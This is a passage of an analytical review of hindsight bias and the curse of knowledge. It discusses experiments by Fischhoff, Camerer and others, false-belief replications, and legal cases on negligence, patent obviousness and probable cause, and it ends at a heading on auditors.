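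RAFT also explains why people who know more about a subject tend to show less bias. They have fewer gaps in their knowledge to fill. Hertwig and colleagues simulated people comparing the populations of German cities. Those who knew 30% of the relevant facts showed about seven times as much bias as those who knew 90%. Real participants in one of the earlier studies showed the same relationship, but it was weak (r = −.15).

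If RAFT is right, a warning does not help Peter identify which belief to correct. Bush's charisma now seems like something he has always known, and he cannot tell that he inferred it in December. A record of what he knew in the summer would be more useful. In *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?*, Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) found that helping people retrieve their earlier knowledge reduced the bias.

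### The answer becomes the end of a story

People also want to know why something happened. In *Cognitive process models of hindsight bias*, Blank and Nestler bring together several psychologists' work on this under the name causal model theory. This theory describes why an event seems to have been probable, whereas SARA and RAFT describe how people misremember their own judgments.

Here Peter's memory holds events and beliefs about what causes what. The news of Bush's victory leads him to look for causes, and he connects the ones he finds into an explanation, perhaps that voters wanted a change and Gore failed to excite them. When he thinks back to the summer, he follows that explanation from its beginning, and it leads to Bush. Roese and Vohs discuss Robyn Dawes's argument that people recognise many possible causes and outcomes when they consider the future, but concentrate on a single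 outcome when they look back, and then neglect the part chance played.

According to Roese and Vohs, events with a straightforward causal explanation produce more bias than ambiguous ones. Causal explanation accounts less well for the bias found on Fischhoff's quiz, because someone who learns that absinthe is a liqueur has hardly anything to explain. The theory seems most relevant to the feeling that an event had to happen.

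A warning might work if it made Peter doubt that his explanation was the only possible one. Asking him to ignore the result is less likely to work, because he would still have his explanation. He could sincerely believe that the voters' mood had been visible all along and would have persuaded him in the summer.

### Ease looks like obviousness

All these theories concern what people remember. People also notice how easily an answer comes to mind, and may take that ease as a sign that the question is easy. In *Adult Egocentrism* (1996), Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby tested this with anagrams, which have no causal history and don't require weighing evidence.

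Kelley and Jacoby asked participants to judge how difficult anagrams (such as FSCAR for "scarf") would be for other people. Some participants solved each anagram before judging it. Others saw the solution next to the anagram, so they could not experience how hard it was to solve and had to rely on a theory of what makes anagrams difficult. Those who had solved the anagrams were better at predicting which ones other people would find hard.

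Participants' own experience could also mislead them. Some had read certain solution words earlier in the session. They solved the anagrams of those words faster and judged them easier for others, even though the others would not have read the words beforehand. They attributed their speed to the anagrams rather than to their earlier reading.

This is a very simple form of the curse of knowledge. Unlike Fischhoff's participants, who could see that someone had circled the answer, people who read a word some time ago may not realise that it is helping them. A warning that points this out gives them new information.

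In *Becoming Famous Overnight* (Jacoby, Brown and colleagues, 1989), participants read the names of people who were not famous and a day later mistook some of the names for those of famous people. They did not make this mistake when tested immediately. Jacoby and colleagues suggest that people could avoid it by remembering where they had seen the name, by requiring a stronger feeling of familiarity before calling a name famous, or by judging more analytically.

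A warning could encourage any of these, but the last has a drawback. In the anagram experiments, people who could not use their own experience of solving the anagrams were not misled by it, but they also lost a good guide to how difficult the anagrams were.

The same misreading may affect what people think they can see. Blank, Musch and Pohl describe experiments in which a blurred picture gradually became clear. People who already knew what it showed greatly overestimated how early they, or others, would have recognised it.

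### Separating lost memories from biased reconstruction

When someone remembers an estimate as closer to the truth than it was, learning the answer may have made the original estimate harder to retrieve, or the person may have forgotten it anyway and reconstructed it with a bias. In 1998, Edgar Erdfelder and Axel Buchner published a method for distinguishing these possibilities, using a multinomial model that represents possible events as a tree with a probability on each branch.

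In outline, a participant recalls the original estimate with probability r. If that fails, the participant reconstructs it, and with probability b the reconstruction is biased towards the answer. Recollection bias is how much lower r is when participants have learned the answer, and reconstruction bias is b.

Fischhoff's second quiz experiment illustrates the arithmetic. His participants recalled 66% of their estimates exactly if they had not learned the answers and 53% if they had, which gives a recollection bias of .13. Among those who had learned the answers, 72% of errors went towards the answer and 28% away from it. If unbiased errors are equally likely to go either way, another 28% went towards the answer by chance. The remaining 44% were biased, so b is about .44. This calculation is simpler than the real model and leaves out exact matches that were lucky guesses.

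Erdfelder and Buchner found firm evidence only of reconstruction bias. In 2007, Erdfelder, Brandt and Bröder found that learning the answer also made people's original estimates harder to recall. Groß and Bayen (2017) nevertheless describe reconstruction bias as more prominent than this effect on recall, and Roese and Vohs reach a similar view. Most of the bias would therefore probably remain even if the answer did not impair people's memory of their estimates.

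People who remember more of their estimates have less to reconstruct. Hertwig and colleagues cite a study in which Pohl asked researchers and second-year students about facts from psychology, such as when a well-known book appeared. The researchers later recalled 33% of their original estimates exactly, and the students 19%. Memory may also partly explain differences between age groups. In *Hindsight Bias From 3 to 95 Years of Age*, Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011) found hindsight bias in every age group they tested, and more of it among preschoolers and older adults.

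A warning given after the answer cannot restore a forgotten estimate, so at best it reduces b. In the hypothetical design, people have no original estimate to recall and must rely entirely on reconstruction. So must anyone judging what another person could have known.

### How much to subtract

Someone who accepts a warning still has to decide on the size of the correction. Camerer and colleagues' proportion w, the share of the distance to certainty that the answer moves people, shows why this is difficult. If p is the probability an uninformed person would give the correct answer, and q is the probability that seems right after learning it, then

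q = w + (1 − w)p, and so p = (q − w) / (1 − w)

Suppose q is 60%. The uninformed figure is then 56% if w is .1, 50% if w is .2, and 43% if w is .3. A person who knows the answer can observe q but not w. To measure w, they would need to compare q with a judgment that the answer had not affected, which is the judgment they are trying to recover.

Fischhoff told his warned participants the average error, but they could not work out w for any particular question from it. Not knowing w does not explain why they made no correction on average. Perhaps each person looked at each answer, found what seemed like good reasons for it, and decided that the warning applied to other questions.

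### When the answer is a surprise

People can partly judge how much an answer has changed their beliefs by how much it surprised them. If the result astonished Peter, he has good reason to think he did not expect it.

Surprise can reverse hindsight bias. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Yopchick and Kim (2012) in which participants read about a fictional battle between the Hutu and the Tutsi. Some also learned who had won and read one further fact. All participants estimated how likely each result would seem to a reader who did not know the winner. Those who read that the Hutu were better disciplined and had won showed hindsight bias. Those who instead read an irrelevant fact, that the Hutu had begun by marching west, did not. When the better-disciplined Hutu lost, participants thought that naive readers would have considered a Hutu victory more likely.

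SARA can explain this pattern, because a fact about Hutu discipline brings to mind other reasons to expect a Hutu victory, whoever won. But in Bernstein and colleagues' description, the comparison group received neither the result nor the extra fact, so the fact alone may have raised the estimates for the Hutu. In a cleaner test, both groups would receive the fact and only one would learn who won.

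In causal model theory, surprise can either increase or reduce hindsight bias. An unexpected result makes people search harder for an explanation. If they find one, the surprise fades and the result seems to have been predictable. If they do not, the surprise remains and they take it as a sign that they could not have known. Roese and Vohs report that surprising outcomes can increase the bias, but only when people can explain them. A warning might therefore help more if people immediately noted how surprised they were, before they had made sense of the result.

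### Is the bias a by-product of learning?

Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that hindsight bias is a side effect of keeping knowledge up to date, which is useful even though it makes people misremember their old judgments. When Peter infers that Bush is charismatic, he may well be right, and the inference will help him if Bush runs again. People need their current beliefs to be as accurate as possible, and they seldom need to remember the beliefs they have replaced.

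*A rational account of anchor effects in hindsight bias* (2021) extends the argument to remembering. It treats recall as a statistical problem in which a person reconstructs an earlier estimate, using the correct answer as evidence. This is reasonable if people's estimates tend to be near the truth. For example, someone who vaguely remembers guessing the height of the Eiffel Tower can recall the guess more accurately by taking the real height into account. The model also reproduces the finding that an answer biases recall only if it seems plausible.

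Fischhoff drew the opposite conclusion about learning. In a passage that Hertwig and colleagues quote, he argued that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them test their beliefs too weakly and see little reason to change them. Peter picked Gore because Gore's party was in power. If he now thinks he picked Bush, he will not ask whether that clue was reliable. Blank, Musch and Pohl note that surprisingly little research has directly examined how the bias affects learning from experience.

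The by-product argument convincingly explains why people's knowledge changes and why they make some memory errors. It is a weaker defence of Fischhoff's warned participants, because a sensible learner would also have used his warning about the error.

### Predictions that separate the theories

Many results, including the failure of warnings, fit several theories, so the useful experiments are those where the theories predict different outcomes. Kreis, Pachur and Groß (2021), in *Hindsight bias in the absence of outcome knowledge*, contrast knowledge updating with anchoring, in which people start from the correct number and adjust too little. Someone who estimates one country's population and then learns the populations of several others may revise their idea of how large countries generally are. If their memory of the first estimate then shifts, updating can explain the shift but anchoring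 on the correct answer cannot, because they never saw that answer.

Asking people to list reasons for an outcome can separate the effect of causal explanation from that of how easily reasons come to mind. If the content of the reasons matters, a longer list should make the outcome seem more inevitable. But if ease matters, a long list could make it seem less inevitable, because people who struggle to find a tenth reason may conclude that the outcome was not so obvious. Blank, Musch and Pohl report that the difficulty of finding reasons can have an effect regardless of how good the reasons are.

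The rehearsal experiments would also be more informative if one group rehearsed digits only while learning the answer and another only while trying to recall their first estimate. If the bias decreased only in the first group, it would arise when people learn the answer, and a later warning would come too late to prevent it. If the bias decreased only in the second group, it would arise during recall, and a warning given then would be more likely to help.

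## Predicting what less informed people think

When Fischhoff asked students to guess how strangers had judged his historical passages, they lost nothing by guessing badly. Economists could therefore dismiss the curse of knowledge as careless thinking. Camerer and colleagues expected this objection and two others: participants in earlier studies never found out how wrong they were, and they did not have to compete with anyone who judged better. Their experiments addressed these objections by including financial incentives, feedback and a market.

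### Trading on other people's forecasts

Camerer and colleagues began by asking 51 students at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, to forecast the 1980 earnings of eight real but little-known companies. For each company, the students had a report from the investment service Value Line and the earnings per share for the previous ten years. They earned $1 for every forecast within 10% of the actual figure.

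Two months later, two groups of nine other Wharton students received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. They traded certificates that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average forecast. If that average was $1.27 a share, the certificate paid $1.27, whatever the company had earned. To price it correctly, a trader had to ignore the actual earnings.

The market for each company had two four-minute trading periods. Traders began each period with two certificates and $50 and called out bids and offers. They could sell certificates they did not own and pay the dividend themselves, so a trader who thought the price was too high could keep selling. Before, between and after the two periods, all the traders wrote down their estimates of the first group's average and earned 25 cents if they came within 10% of it.

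The report on one company, Diamond Shamrock, shows how knowing the true figure could mislead a trader. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 earnings by about 30 cents and should have a smaller effect in 1980. A trader who knows the 1980 figure can easily attribute the rise to those 30 cents and assume that the first group noticed them too, even though they are one remark among many to someone who doesn't know the figure.

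Camerer and colleagues measured the bias as a proportion, w, which is the share of the gap between the first group's average forecast and the actual earnings that a trader's estimate covered. If the first group had forecast $3.40 for Diamond Shamrock (an invented figure) and the actual earnings were $3.66, a trader who estimated $3.53 would have a bias of .13/.26, or .50.

Prices settled between the first group's average and the actual earnings, so the traders neither ignored what they knew nor assumed that everyone knew it. Trading tended to reduce the bias in prices, which was smaller in the second period than in the first in 11 of 13 comparisons, though only four of these reductions were significant, even at the lenient 10% level. About half of the traders' own estimates did not clearly move either way. Of the 131 that did, 83 became less biased and 48 more biased.

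Camerer and colleagues also asked MBA students at the University of Chicago to make the same estimates without trading, for $1 each time they came within 10%. Nineteen students received no feedback and 13 learned the first group's average after every guess, but both sets of students were about equally biased. The traders' final estimates were about half as biased as the Chicago students', although the difference was significant for only three of the eight companies. Another 31 Chicago students, who did not know the 1980 earnings, guessed the first group's average without any consistent error, so the bias came from knowing the earnings and not from differences between the two universities.

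Camerer and colleagues show that the bias persists when people are paid for accuracy. They also conclude that incentives do not reduce it, but their design cannot show this because it had no unpaid group for comparison. The finding on feedback is also uncertain, because a moderate improvement could easily go undetected in a group of 13. The traders also differed from the Chicago students in ways other than trading. They had taken part in earlier market experiments, and by the end they were estimating each figure for the third time. Either difference could account for some of the improvement.

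### Why the market helped

Economists often argue that markets correct irrational behaviour by driving irrational traders out of business. Nobody was likely to go bankrupt in these experiments, so Camerer and colleagues suggested instead that less biased traders act earlier or more often, and that the others learn from them.

This could work only if less biased traders have some idea that they are less biased. After the experiment, Camerer and colleagues offered the traders $2 for correctly predicting their own rank. The correlations between predicted and actual ranks were .99 and .60 for trading profits in the two markets, and .58 and .78 for earnings from estimates. These figures probably overstate self-knowledge, because the traders had already seen most of their results.

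Less biased traders acted only slightly more often. They made 55.8% of the bids, offers and acceptances, excluding those by traders with exactly median bias, compared with the 50% expected if bias made no difference. Traders who estimated the first group's average more accurately did not reliably profit more from trading. The rank correlation between earnings from estimates and earnings from trading was .39 in one market and −.03 in the other. Camerer and colleagues conclude that the improvement came from more rational traders being more active, but the difference in activity is too small to support that.

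Traders may also have learned from the price itself. Someone who values a certificate at $3.60 and watches others sell it for $3.50 has a reason to reconsider, even if the sellers are no more active than anyone else. An experimenter could test this by showing people one another's estimates without letting them trade. Under either explanation, the market can reduce the bias only if some traders are less biased than others. If everyone had the same w of .3, they would agree on a price that was wrong by that proportion, and nobody would see a reason to sell.

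### Paying for information that does harm

People can avoid information that they know will distort their predictions. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) tested whether they do.

In the first experiment, 14 students tried to solve a puzzle, and 99 others predicted how long one of the solvers would take. About half of the predictors knew the solution. Predictors earned one cent for each second of the predicted time, but nothing if the solver finished sooner. The solvers took 422 seconds on average, including the eight who had not finished by the 600-second limit. Predictors who did not know the solution guessed 281 seconds, and those who did guessed 216. The informed predictors earned less, $1.46 compared with $1.77.

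Another 53 students chose whether to receive the earnings of an informed or an uninformed predictor. They expected informed predictors to earn more, and 33 of them (62%) chose an informed predictor. The evidence that students held this mistaken expectation is stronger than the evidence that it cost them money. The difference in earnings between the two kinds of predictor had a p-value of .07, and the 62% did not differ clearly from an even split.

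The second experiment tested whether people would pay to learn an answer before predicting how many uninformed people would find it. Sixty-six business students watched three clips, each of which alternated between two nearly identical pictures. In one pair, a helicopter's shadow was missing from one picture. The students guessed what percentage of uninformed classmates would spot the difference, and earned $10 if they were within two points or $5 if they were within five. For one clip they did not know the difference beforehand, for another they did, and for the third they could pay $0.50 to open an envelope that revealed it. Only 20% of uninformed students spotted the difference.

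| What the student knew | Mean guess | Mean earnings from the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the difference | 30% | $1.21 |
| Told the difference | 58% | $0.45 |
| Had the choice, left the envelope closed (47 students) | 35% | $1.49 |
| Had the choice, opened the envelope (19 students) | 55% | $0.00 |

The students who opened the envelope may have differed from the others in other ways, but the first two rows compare the same 66 people and show a similar gap. Working out the answer did not prevent the bias, since the 13 uninformed students who spotted the difference by themselves guessed that 63% of their classmates would too. By contrast, in Kelley and Jacoby's anagram experiments, people who solved the problems themselves were better at predicting which ones others would find hard. They could compare how long different anagrams had taken them, whereas a student who had spotted one missing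 shadow had nothing to compare it with.

In a third experiment, 59 students chose six times between the guesses of informed and uninformed people from the second experiment, and paid $0.10 whenever they chose an informed one. From the third round onwards, they also learned what percentage had actually spotted the difference. The share who chose an informed guesser rose from 22% in the first round to 37% in the second, then fell to 19% by the sixth. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a similar result from Colin Camerer's auctions with 18 people. At first, most participants offered money to learn the companies' true earnings. After four rounds, very few did, and some wanted to be paid to receive them. These people had learned to avoid harmful information, which is a different skill from ignoring information they already have.

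Loewenstein and colleagues warn against applying their results to every kind of question. Their puzzles have solutions that look obvious once someone points them out, but the answer to a trivia question can help a predictor, because a surprising answer is a sign that few people will know it. This is compatible with the bias Fischhoff found on trivia questions, since seeing the answers can make people overestimate how many others would know them and still help them tell hard questions from easy ones.

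People may get worse at predicting what others know as the answers become familiar. In an experiment reported in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022), 131 students answered 40 trivia questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated how many people would know each one without studying. They did this three times. By the third round, their estimates were less accurate on average, and they were worse at telling hard questions from easy ones.

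Tullis and Feder think the students lost a useful clue when they learned the answers. In the first round, students who couldn't answer a question, or took a long time over it, could take that as a sign that other people would find it hard. In a further experiment, Tullis and Feder made people rely less on their own knowledge, but this did not improve people's estimates. If Tullis and Feder are right, trying harder to ignore an answer cannot help much, because learning it has removed information the person needs.

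### Tappers and experts

The best-known demonstration of the curse of knowledge comes from Elizabeth Newton's unpublished 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford. Newton asked "tappers" to choose a well-known song from a list of 25 and tap its rhythm on a table for a listener, who tried to name it. Listeners identified 2.5% of the 120 songs, or three, according to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, a sermon illustration. The tappers had predicted 50%, according to an online note also called *Tappers and Listeners*.

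These sources suggest that most people know the study through retellings. Even if the figures are correct, the gap between 50% and 2.5% does not measure the curse of knowledge alone, because people who do not know the song may also overestimate how often listeners will identify it. In the picture experiment, students who had not been told what the difference was expected 30% of their classmates to spot it, but only 20% did. A cleaner measure would compare the tappers' predictions with those of people who heard the tapping without knowing the song.

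In 1999, Pamela Hinds tested how well experts with years of practice predict the time a beginner needs to learn a task. The training company OpenSesame describes the task as learning to use a mobile phone, for example to save and erase voicemail messages, though Loewenstein and colleagues call the device a telephone headset. Experts predicted beginners' times less accurately than people with moderate experience did. Hinds also tried to correct the predictions, for instance by making people aware of problems that could arise during the task, but the experts still underestimated how long beginners would need.

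People can't be randomly assigned to be experts, so the experts may have differed from the other participants in more than expertise, such as in how quickly they had learned to use the phone. But the result fits Tullis and Feder's explanation. People with moderate experience know what the task involves and can probably still remember what confused them.

### Do adults make a child's mistake?

Psychologists test young children's understanding of other minds with false-belief tasks. In a typical task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and someone moves it while he is away. Young children often say that Maxi will look where the chocolate is now. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) argued that adults make a similar error, which a sensitive enough measure can detect.

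In a study by Birch and Bloom, adults read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges the containers, so that a red one now stands where the blue one was. Some participants were told that the violin was now in the red container, some that it was in a purple one, and some only that it was in "another container". All of them estimated how likely Vicki was to look first in each container. For the red container, the average estimate was 34% among those who knew the violin was there, 23% among those who did not know where it was, and 19% among those who knew it was in the purple one. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowing where the violin is misleads adults when Vicki might plausibly look there.

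Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the task seven times with a total of 3,074 people. The effect of knowing that the violin was in the red container was d = 0.20, less than half of the 0.47 they calculated from the original results. With only about 50 people in each condition, Birch and Bloom would have had a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small. In two of the seven experiments, people who knew the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one a higher average rating than people who did not know where the violin was. Knowledge of the violin's location cannot explain this, though only one of the two differences was significant. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt concluded that the effect may be too small to matter in everyday life.

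In *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?*, Farrar and Ostojić (2018) suspected that the effect had shrunk because many of Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's participants had a different ethnic background from Vicki. They ran three experiments with 1,308 people, using characters who were similar to the participants, characters who were not, and a dog. They found the bias, but their results did not support this explanation. In the largest experiment, people who knew where the ball was gave that container a 40% probability, compared with 29% among those who did not know. Across the three experiments the effect was d = 0.31, or 0.39 when calculated as the other two teams had done, without a statistical adjustment.

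The evidence still supports the claim that adults are somewhat biased by what they know about the object's location, by perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The explanation is less certain, because Farrar and Ostojić's informed participants read the name of one particular container, while the others read only "another container". The mention alone may have drawn attention to that container. Most adults also gave a good deal of weight to Vicki's false belief. They had an advantage over Fischhoff's participants, because they knew exactly what Vicki believed. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning* (2021) points out that hindsight tasks, unlike the false-belief task, require judgments about uncertain beliefs.

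### Payment, feedback and competition compared with warnings

Payment does not seem to work any better than a warning. The students Camerer and colleagues tested remained biased even though they were paid for accuracy, and Tullis and Feder cite a 1995 study by Kennedy in which rewards and penalties did not reduce the bias in accounting decisions. Money can make people try harder, but Fischhoff had already found that telling people to try harder had little effect. Directing people's attention to the other person does not help either. In two experiments reported in *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* (2020), participants who received such an instruction, before or during the task, were no less biased.

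Feedback has worked better, but its effect seems to depend on what people can learn from it. Debby Damen and colleagues found in *Lifting the curse of knowing* that people who received feedback adjusted their judgments of another person's perspective more than people who did not. In an earlier conference paper, also called *Lifting the Curse of Knowing*, readers who had learned what the characters in a story knew made more accurate inferences in later trials. That lesson may carry over easily from one story to the next. The students in Camerer and colleagues' experiment learned the average forecast for one company and then had to estimate the average forecast for another, whose true earnings might lie on the other side of the forecast. They learned from the feedback how wrong they had been, but not how much to correct the next estimate.

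Competition produced the largest improvement, reducing the bias by about half, whereas Fischhoff's full warning did not reduce it. That estimate comes from two markets of nine people, and nobody has established how much of the reduction was due to trading. All three remedies also require someone to find out what uninformed people think before paying others to predict it, correcting their predictions, or letting them trade on it. Camerer and colleagues could pay a dividend only because 51 students had already made their forecasts. Anyone with such forecasts can use them directly, so these remedies are mainly useful if the improvement carries over to questions that no uninformed group has answered.

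## Courts, patents and audits

In a negligence case, the court must judge defendants by what they could have known before the accident. Everyone in the courtroom knows that the accident happened, so the court has no uninformed group to consult. The usual safeguard is for the judge to tell jurors to disregard the outcome. Similar warnings in laboratory experiments left most of the bias in place, but the participants were answering quiz questions or reading short passages. Jurors hear witnesses on both sides and have a legal standard to apply, which might help them set the outcome aside.

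### The Duluth flood case

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested such an instruction on 76 Stanford undergraduates. In their story, the city of Duluth has a drawbridge over a river that normally freezes in winter. The city pays an operator during the busy months and has to decide whether to pay for one in winter too. The operator could prevent a flood by raising the bridge if ice or debris jammed under it and dammed the river.

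The students watched a slide show with a half-hour recording by actors. The foresight group listened to a planning committee's hearing about whether to hire a winter operator, while the other students listened to a trial. In the trial, the city had decided against the operator, a barge and ice had lodged under the bridge in its first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing.

Six witnesses gave nearly the same testimony in every version. A meteorologist said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years. An engineer warned that ice or loose boats could cause a flood. The chairman of the city's disaster commission attacked the engineer's credibility. Two dock inspectors disagreed about how often boats had broken loose.

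All the students applied a rule that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so the city needed an operator only if the annual chance of a flood was above 10%.

| Group | People | Said the city should hire an operator, or was liable for not hiring one |
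|---|---|---|
| Foresight (hearing) | 25 | 6 (24.0%) |
| Hindsight (trial) | 26 | 15 (57.7%) |
| Hindsight with a further warning | 25 | 14 (56.0%) |

When they discuss the result, Kamin and Rachlinski report 57% for hindsight. This figure combines the warned and unwarned trial groups (29 of 51).

The judge told even the "unwarned" jurors to disregard the outcome. He instructed both trial groups to estimate the probability from the information available when the city made its decision, "not as of now". At the start, he also told the warned group that this might be difficult because the accident had already occurred, and asked them to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end, he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might have happened differently or not at all. The defence lawyer made a similar appeal.

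The extra warning made a difference of one or two percentage points, but this estimate is very rough because the groups were so small. The 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 29 points to an increase of about 25. The gap between foresight and hindsight was 34 points, so the warning could have removed most of the bias without producing a statistically significant difference. Some bias did survive, because the 56% in the warned hindsight group is still clearly more than the 24% in the foresight group.

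Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that jurors may have missed or ignored the warning during a long trial. Jurors may also have heard it but not acted on it. In the experiments where thinking about other outcomes had reduced hindsight bias, participants had to state reasons or list facts, whereas these jurors only had to imagine other outcomes.

The students also estimated the annual probability of a flood. In hindsight, those who found the city liable gave an average of 17.8%, and those who did not gave 6.5%. In foresight, those who wanted an operator gave 15.9%, and those who did not gave 7.0%. Combined, these figures give averages of about 13% in hindsight and 9% in foresight. This four-point difference is less than half the shift that Fischhoff found on his quiz, but the two averages fall on opposite sides of the 10% line, so the yes-or-no verdicts differed by more than 30 points. Kamin and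 Rachlinski acknowledge that students may instead have decided on liability first and then chosen a number to match.

As in Hedden's derailment example, the jurors may have had a reason to raise their estimates. The witnesses disagreed about the danger, and a flood in the bridge's first winter is some evidence that the engineer was right. Suppose a juror thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. A flood is three times as likely under the higher figure, so the juror should now favour that figure by three to one, which raises the average estimate from 10% to 12.5%. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, argues that courts have concentrated on keeping outcomes away from jurors even though a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. In the Duluth case, though, the judge had limited the question to what the city knew at the time, so a juror who used the flood to settle the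 witnesses' disagreement was not answering the question the judge had set.

Kamin and Rachlinski discuss further weaknesses. A trial invites people to assign blame, which a planning meeting does not, although both groups had to apply the same 10% rule. The foresight group may have been the mistaken one, if people underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. This seems unlikely given the meteorologist's figures, since the river was dangerously high in only about 8% of years and a flood also required something to block the bridge. The students judged alone, without the deliberation of a real jury, and nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof.

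### Would the invention have been obvious?

In the United States, an inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious, when it was made, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". The legal scholar Gregory Mandel divides this test into three steps in *The Non-Obvious Problem*. The decision maker works out what such a person would already have known, decides how large an advance the law requires, and measures how far the invention goes beyond existing knowledge, which lawyers call the prior art.

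Asking whether an invention was obvious is very close to asking whether a body of evidence pointed to a particular answer. The prior art is the evidence, the invention is the answer, and the person of ordinary skill has the evidence without the answer. A juror who has seen the invention can pick out the few earlier devices that lead to it and overlook the many that lead elsewhere. Mandel recommends a standard based on how probable the invention would have been for a skilled person working on the same problem. That would make the resemblance closer still, because experimenters estimate much the same quantity when they put a question to an uninformed group.

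The flood case is a looser comparison because its jurors had to estimate how often an event would occur, not judge whether anyone could have worked out a solution.

Jurors also usually know less about the technology than the skilled person does, which may make the invention look too hard to them even though seeing it may make it look too easy. Mandel attributes the problem to the curse of knowledge, but the claim that people are incapable of judging accurately from another person's perspective is too strong, given how much weight adults give to a character's false belief in the hidden violin experiments.

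Mandel (2006), in *Patently Non-Obvious*, tested how seeing an invention affects judgments of whether it was obvious. According to 271 Patent Blog's *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006), mock jurors read about fictitious inventions under different conditions, and some never learned what the invention was. These jurors were much more likely to call a solution non-obvious than jurors who had seen the invention. Among jurors who judged an invention obvious, those who had seen it were also more confident than those who had not.

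Mandel then gave some jurors instructions, based on real model jury instructions, that named the bias and warned against it, but the instructions did not reduce the bias. This is a more realistic test of legal wording than Fischhoff's quiz, and the result matches that of the Duluth experiment.

Mandel also concluded that hindsight distorts patent decisions more than other legal judgments. Some of the difference may arise because jurors who have not seen an invention can only judge whether some solution to the problem would have been obvious, while those who have seen it judge a specific one. The invention may also be simple once somebody has thought of it. In his later article, Mandel gives Post-it notes as an example of something hard to conceive but easy to make. An HIV vaccine is the reverse, since the goal is obvious but nobody knows how to reach it. Seeing the answer probably reveals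 different things in the two cases, so a single figure for hindsight bias in patent law would mean little.

Courts have tried to control hindsight with legal tests as well as warnings. One such test, the suggestion test, treats a combination of known elements as obvious only if something would have suggested or motivated combining them. Mandel's follow-up paper, *Patently Non-Obvious II*, found no sign that this test led people to call obvious inventions non-obvious, which its critics had feared. The paper also could not show that the test reduced hindsight bias in the way its supporters claimed. The Supreme Court's more general framework, in which the decision maker sets out the prior art, how the invention differs from it and the level of skill in the field, did not solve the problem of hindsight bias either.

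The Supreme Court rejected a rigid use of the suggestion test in *KSR v. Teleflex* in 2007. It said that a factfinder should be "aware, of course, of the distortion caused by hindsight bias" (quoted in Schachtman Law, 2022). Mandel had tried to create the same awareness through instructions.

Mandel recommends splitting the decision so that people do part of the work before they learn what the invention is. He calls this the only known way to eliminate hindsight bias. They must still learn about the invention at some point, because nobody can evaluate a specific invention without knowing what it is (271 Patent Blog, 2006, summarizing Mandel's proposals).

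Patent examiners face the same problem. 271 Patent Blog reports that they were less biased than judges or juries by 0.2 standard deviations, and that judges were as biased as jurors. Mandel's own participants were mock jurors, so these comparisons probably rest on the earlier research he also used. Tan (2022) looked at real applications, including some that examiners rejected as obvious before changing their minds when the applicant objected. Tan argues that examiners are most likely to overestimate obviousness when inventors move into less familiar areas of technology. The reversals are useful evidence because they come from actual decisions, but an examiner may also reverse a rejection to correct an ordinary mistake about the prior art.

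### Sitting judges

Judges have training and experience that undergraduates lack. The law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski have studied judges' errors with Andrew Wistrich, who works at a federal court in California. Their 2002 paper, *Judging by Heuristic*, discusses cognitive illusions in judges' decisions. A result from their later work on police searches surprised them.

American police generally need probable cause to search. A judge may assess this beforehand, when the police ask for a warrant, or afterwards, when the police have searched without one and a defendant wants the evidence excluded. The legal standard is the same, but a judge who rules afterwards knows what the search found. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, gave hypothetical cases to 900 state and federal judges in three experiments. Judges made similar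 rulings whether or not they knew the result, although knowing it did seem to distort their estimates of what a search was likely to find.

This null result deserves more weight than the one from Duluth. If the judges were divided evenly among the experiments and between two conditions, each group had about 150 judges, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 16 percentage points. The hindsight effect on the Duluth verdicts was twice that size.

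The most plausible explanation is that the judges did not base their rulings on their estimates. Courts have decided many search cases, so a judge can compare the facts with those that earlier courts found sufficient, and that comparison comes out the same whether or not the police find drugs. Judges also know from experience that they must ignore the outcome of a search, and may quickly recognise a case that tests whether they do.

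The size of the shift may matter too. In Duluth, the average estimates lay on either side of an explicit 10% cut-off, so a small shift could reverse many verdicts. Probable cause has no numerical cut-off. If most judges thought the facts clearly met or clearly failed the standard, their estimates could shift without changing any rulings.

Mock jurors did worse than judges at assessing searches. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a 1989 experiment by Casper, Benedict and Perry, in which students and adults called for jury service considered a lawsuit against police officers over an allegedly illegal search. Both groups sympathised more with the person suing when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence. But feelings about the two sides can influence a judgment in such a lawsuit more than a ruling on whether to admit evidence, so the difference between the experiments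 may come from the question as much as from legal training.

Training does not protect judges from hindsight bias in general. In 2016, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found that hindsight biased judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. This fits the explanation above, because negligence depends on what someone should have foreseen, and if a judge overestimates how foreseeable the harm was, no separate rule keeps that error out of the decision.

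### Auditors who missed a fraud

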